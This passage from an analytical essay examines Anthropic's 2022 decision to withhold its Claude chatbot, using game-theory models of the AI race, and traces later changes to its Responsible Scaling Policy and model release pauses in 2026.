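If coming second would be five times as bad as launching too soon, the break-even point is a 20% chance of coming second. The low expectations inside OpenAI made $C$ small, but they should have made $B$ small too. If Altman acted on the rumour, he probably valued being first more than his colleagues did.

Anthropic might have lowered $p$ by announcing in the autumn of 2022 that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one. But the announcement would have drawn attention to Claude, which Anthropic wanted to avoid, and OpenAI might not have believed a promise that Anthropic could break at any time.

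The leak is the weakest part of this account. Nobody has publicly traced the rumour to a person who had used Claude or heard about it from Anthropic. It could have come from the papers Anthropic published that year. If so, Anthropic's openness about research contributed to the hurry, and keeping the chatbot more secret would not have helped.

### If another chatbot had started the race

Perhaps neither decision mattered much, because another company would soon have released a successful chatbot. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own "a few months down the line". DeepMind was considering a private beta of Sparrow for 2023. OpenAI had published an inexpensive way to turn a language model into an assistant, and several companies had suitable models.

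Pichai's estimate looks optimistic given Google's record. For almost three years, the company had declined to open its chatbots to the public, and it changed its mind only in an emergency. Even then, it took 68 days to announce Bard and another six weeks to begin admitting the public. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had much less reason to set aside its worries about its reputation.

Earlier launches also suggest that a chatbot had to be useful and popular enough to threaten a company's business before it would start the race. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character Technologies released its chatbots that year too, but Google did not declare a code red over either.

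The most likely substitute was OpenAI's own GPT-4. OpenAI had trained it by August 2022 and intended to release it whatever Anthropic did, so a race was very likely to begin in 2023. By holding back its chatbot, Anthropic alone could delay the race by months, but it had no obvious way to delay it by years.

It is much less certain that a race led by another company would have been the same. If Google had moved first, it would have had no outside threat to its search engine and could have introduced the technology gradually. OpenAI might have had fewer users and raised less money. The pace could have been different too, but nobody has good evidence about how different.

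### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

When he spoke to Perrigo, Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two prisoners each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had stayed silent. Amodei saw the same pattern in an AI industry where the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly.

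The table applies the comparison to the two companies, with Anthropic's payoff listed first in each cell. The numbers are illustrative, and at first only their ranking matters.

| | OpenAI holds back | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anthropic releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If OpenAI holds back, Anthropic gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better for Anthropic in both cases, and the same is true for OpenAI. Two companies that think only of themselves will therefore both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

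The real choices came one after another. Anthropic waited, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic launched Claude three and a half months later. Unlike a prisoner who has stayed silent, Anthropic could change its choice and release Claude at any time. By waiting, it lost a head start, which is a smaller loss than the zero in the table implies.

Taking turns can also make cooperation easier. If the companies play the same game again and again, each can threaten to release everything in future if the other breaks ranks now. Let $\delta$ be how much a company values the next round compared with the present one. Lasting restraint is worth at least as much as one betrayal followed by permanent competition when

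$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least 0.5, that is, if the company cares about the next round at least half as much as about this one. But the "one-time overhang" that Amodei described could not be repeated, so a threat to retaliate in later rounds would have done little to deter a release.

The companies also couldn't verify each other's restraint. Oddly, this would not matter in a true prisoner's dilemma, because releasing pays more whatever the other side does. A rumour about Anthropic should have left OpenAI's decision unchanged. It matters in a related situation that game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose releasing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed launch is embarrassing and the race that follows is expensive. Each company now prefers to wait as long as the other does. If $q$ is the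 probability that the rival will wait, waiting is the better choice when

$$3q > 2q + (1-q)$$

This is true when $q$ is more than one half. A rumour that reduces OpenAI's confidence from 80% to 40% would then reverse its decision, even if the rumour is false.

The assurance game fits the reports of OpenAI's sudden hurry better than the prisoner's dilemma does, but it still makes OpenAI look more cooperative than it was. OpenAI had not agreed to hold back and was mainly waiting for a better model. Its leaders also believed that early releases were good for society, so they would not have agreed that the best outcome was for both companies to wait. Companies that disagree about the best outcome have a harder problem than Amodei's comparison suggests, because being able to verify each other's restraint would not give them a shared reason to hold back.

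Finally, Google, Meta and several start-ups could also have released a chatbot, so one of them might have started the race even if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to hold back. If five rivals each had a 90% chance of holding back for a year, independently of one another, the chance that all five would do so would be $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

Amodei told Perrigo he wanted to "change the ecosystem" so that everyone had an incentive to act responsibly. His method was a "race to the top", in which a company's safety measures put pressure on its competitors to match them. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 could not work that way at the time, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it. Competitors therefore had no example to follow, and customers had no reason to reward Anthropic.

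### What waiting cost Anthropic

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it, NDTV reported. Perrigo thought it had likely cost the company billions of dollars, but neither he nor Amodei gave a calculation.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to Goldman, which shows how valuable the lead could be. By holding back in 2022, Anthropic gave up a chance to build a business of that size, and that chance may have been small. Anthropic would have needed to hire very quickly and find a great deal of computing power while competing with OpenAI, which had GPT-4 almost ready.

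Daily Sabah's reprint of the Reuters article describes Anthropic as having spent about three years catching up. The 2022 delay can explain only part of that. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. The gap in reasoning models had a technical cause unrelated to when Anthropic released its first chatbot.

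Being first did not make OpenAI's position secure either. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Google had just released Gemini 3, and its Gemini service had reached 650 million monthly users. Altman delayed other projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans, to focus on improving ChatGPT.

Withholding Claude improved Anthropic's reputation among people in AI safety. Perrigo found that many of them considered Amodei more credible than other chief executives who issued similar warnings, because they saw the decision as a sign that he put safety before money and fame. By 2024 Anthropic had about 500 employees and had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Its reputation may have helped it recruit and raise money, but investors also had a commercial reason to back one of the few companies able to build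 models like Claude.

Anthropic's position in 2026 suggests that the delay was not a lasting commercial disaster. Reuters dated the reversal to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. OpenAI responded by putting more resources into business software and its own coding product. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

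None of this proves that waiting helped Anthropic. It succeeded mainly with business customers, and it might have done so sooner if it had started selling in 2022. Losing the consumer market may have pushed it towards businesses, which turned out well, but Amodei did not give this as a reason for the delay. The evidence does show that a company could launch more than three months after ChatGPT and still become one of the leaders.

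The reputation has lasted less well. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

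### The end of the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's later policy suggests that it no longer expects one company's restraint to do much by itself. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old version, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, before the necessary safeguards were ready.

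Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence services.

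The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

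Anthropic's announcement does not mention the 2022 decision, but the argument fits what happened then. An important difference is that the old policy was supposed to keep Anthropic's models safe even during a race, when waiting for safeguards puts a company at the greatest disadvantage, rather than to avoid starting one.

Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

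This rule commits Anthropic to wait only when no competitor is close. The first Claude was far too weak for it to apply. Even if the rule had covered chatbots, it would not have required Anthropic to hold Claude back in 2022, because OpenAI was already selling InstructGPT and building on the same method.

Soon after the new policy came out, Williams and Freund of GovAI, which researches AI governance, assessed it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, they were mainly worried about the loss of the promise to pause. They thought this loss made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. An actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious.

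Williams and Freund became more positive on reflection, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The first version of the old policy let Anthropic relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, but the second already let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A promise to pause also gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models had not reached the next level. Williams and Freund preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that made commitments it would not keep.

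Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise its commitments. As in the earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier, people heard a firmer promise than the company says it made.

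### Models withheld in 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic restricted a model anyway. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software weaknesses, to selected partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

This restraint was very different from that of 2022. Anthropic announced the model, explained the danger and let defenders use it first, so outsiders gained something from the delay. It also gave up its earlier caution about demonstrations. Amodei has since cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Such a statement may persuade governments to act, but every competitor can also learn from it what to build.

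OpenAI similarly chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had not published a safety standard for the chatbot to meet. Waiting was easier for OpenAI in September than for Anthropic in 2022, because OpenAI already had a strong model on the market and was only postponing an improvement.

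By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models that the public had not seen. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees wanted future models to stay inside the companies, and others wanted training to stop, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

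On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News, and had put off the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no security or safety incident had caused the training delay. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* added that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

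*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The 2022 delay had lasted at least twice that long when ChatGPT appeared, but Anthropic was then a small company with no customers.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. This is weak evidence against Amodei's view that markets penalise caution, because one morning's trading can have many causes. There were rumours that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of how powerful its unreleased models were.

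The new delay also addresses a danger that keeping Claude internal in 2022 did not. A company can now speed up the race without releasing anything, by using an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to voluntarily test a 14-day wait before it uses a new model this way. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, from every company whose new model is significantly more powerful.
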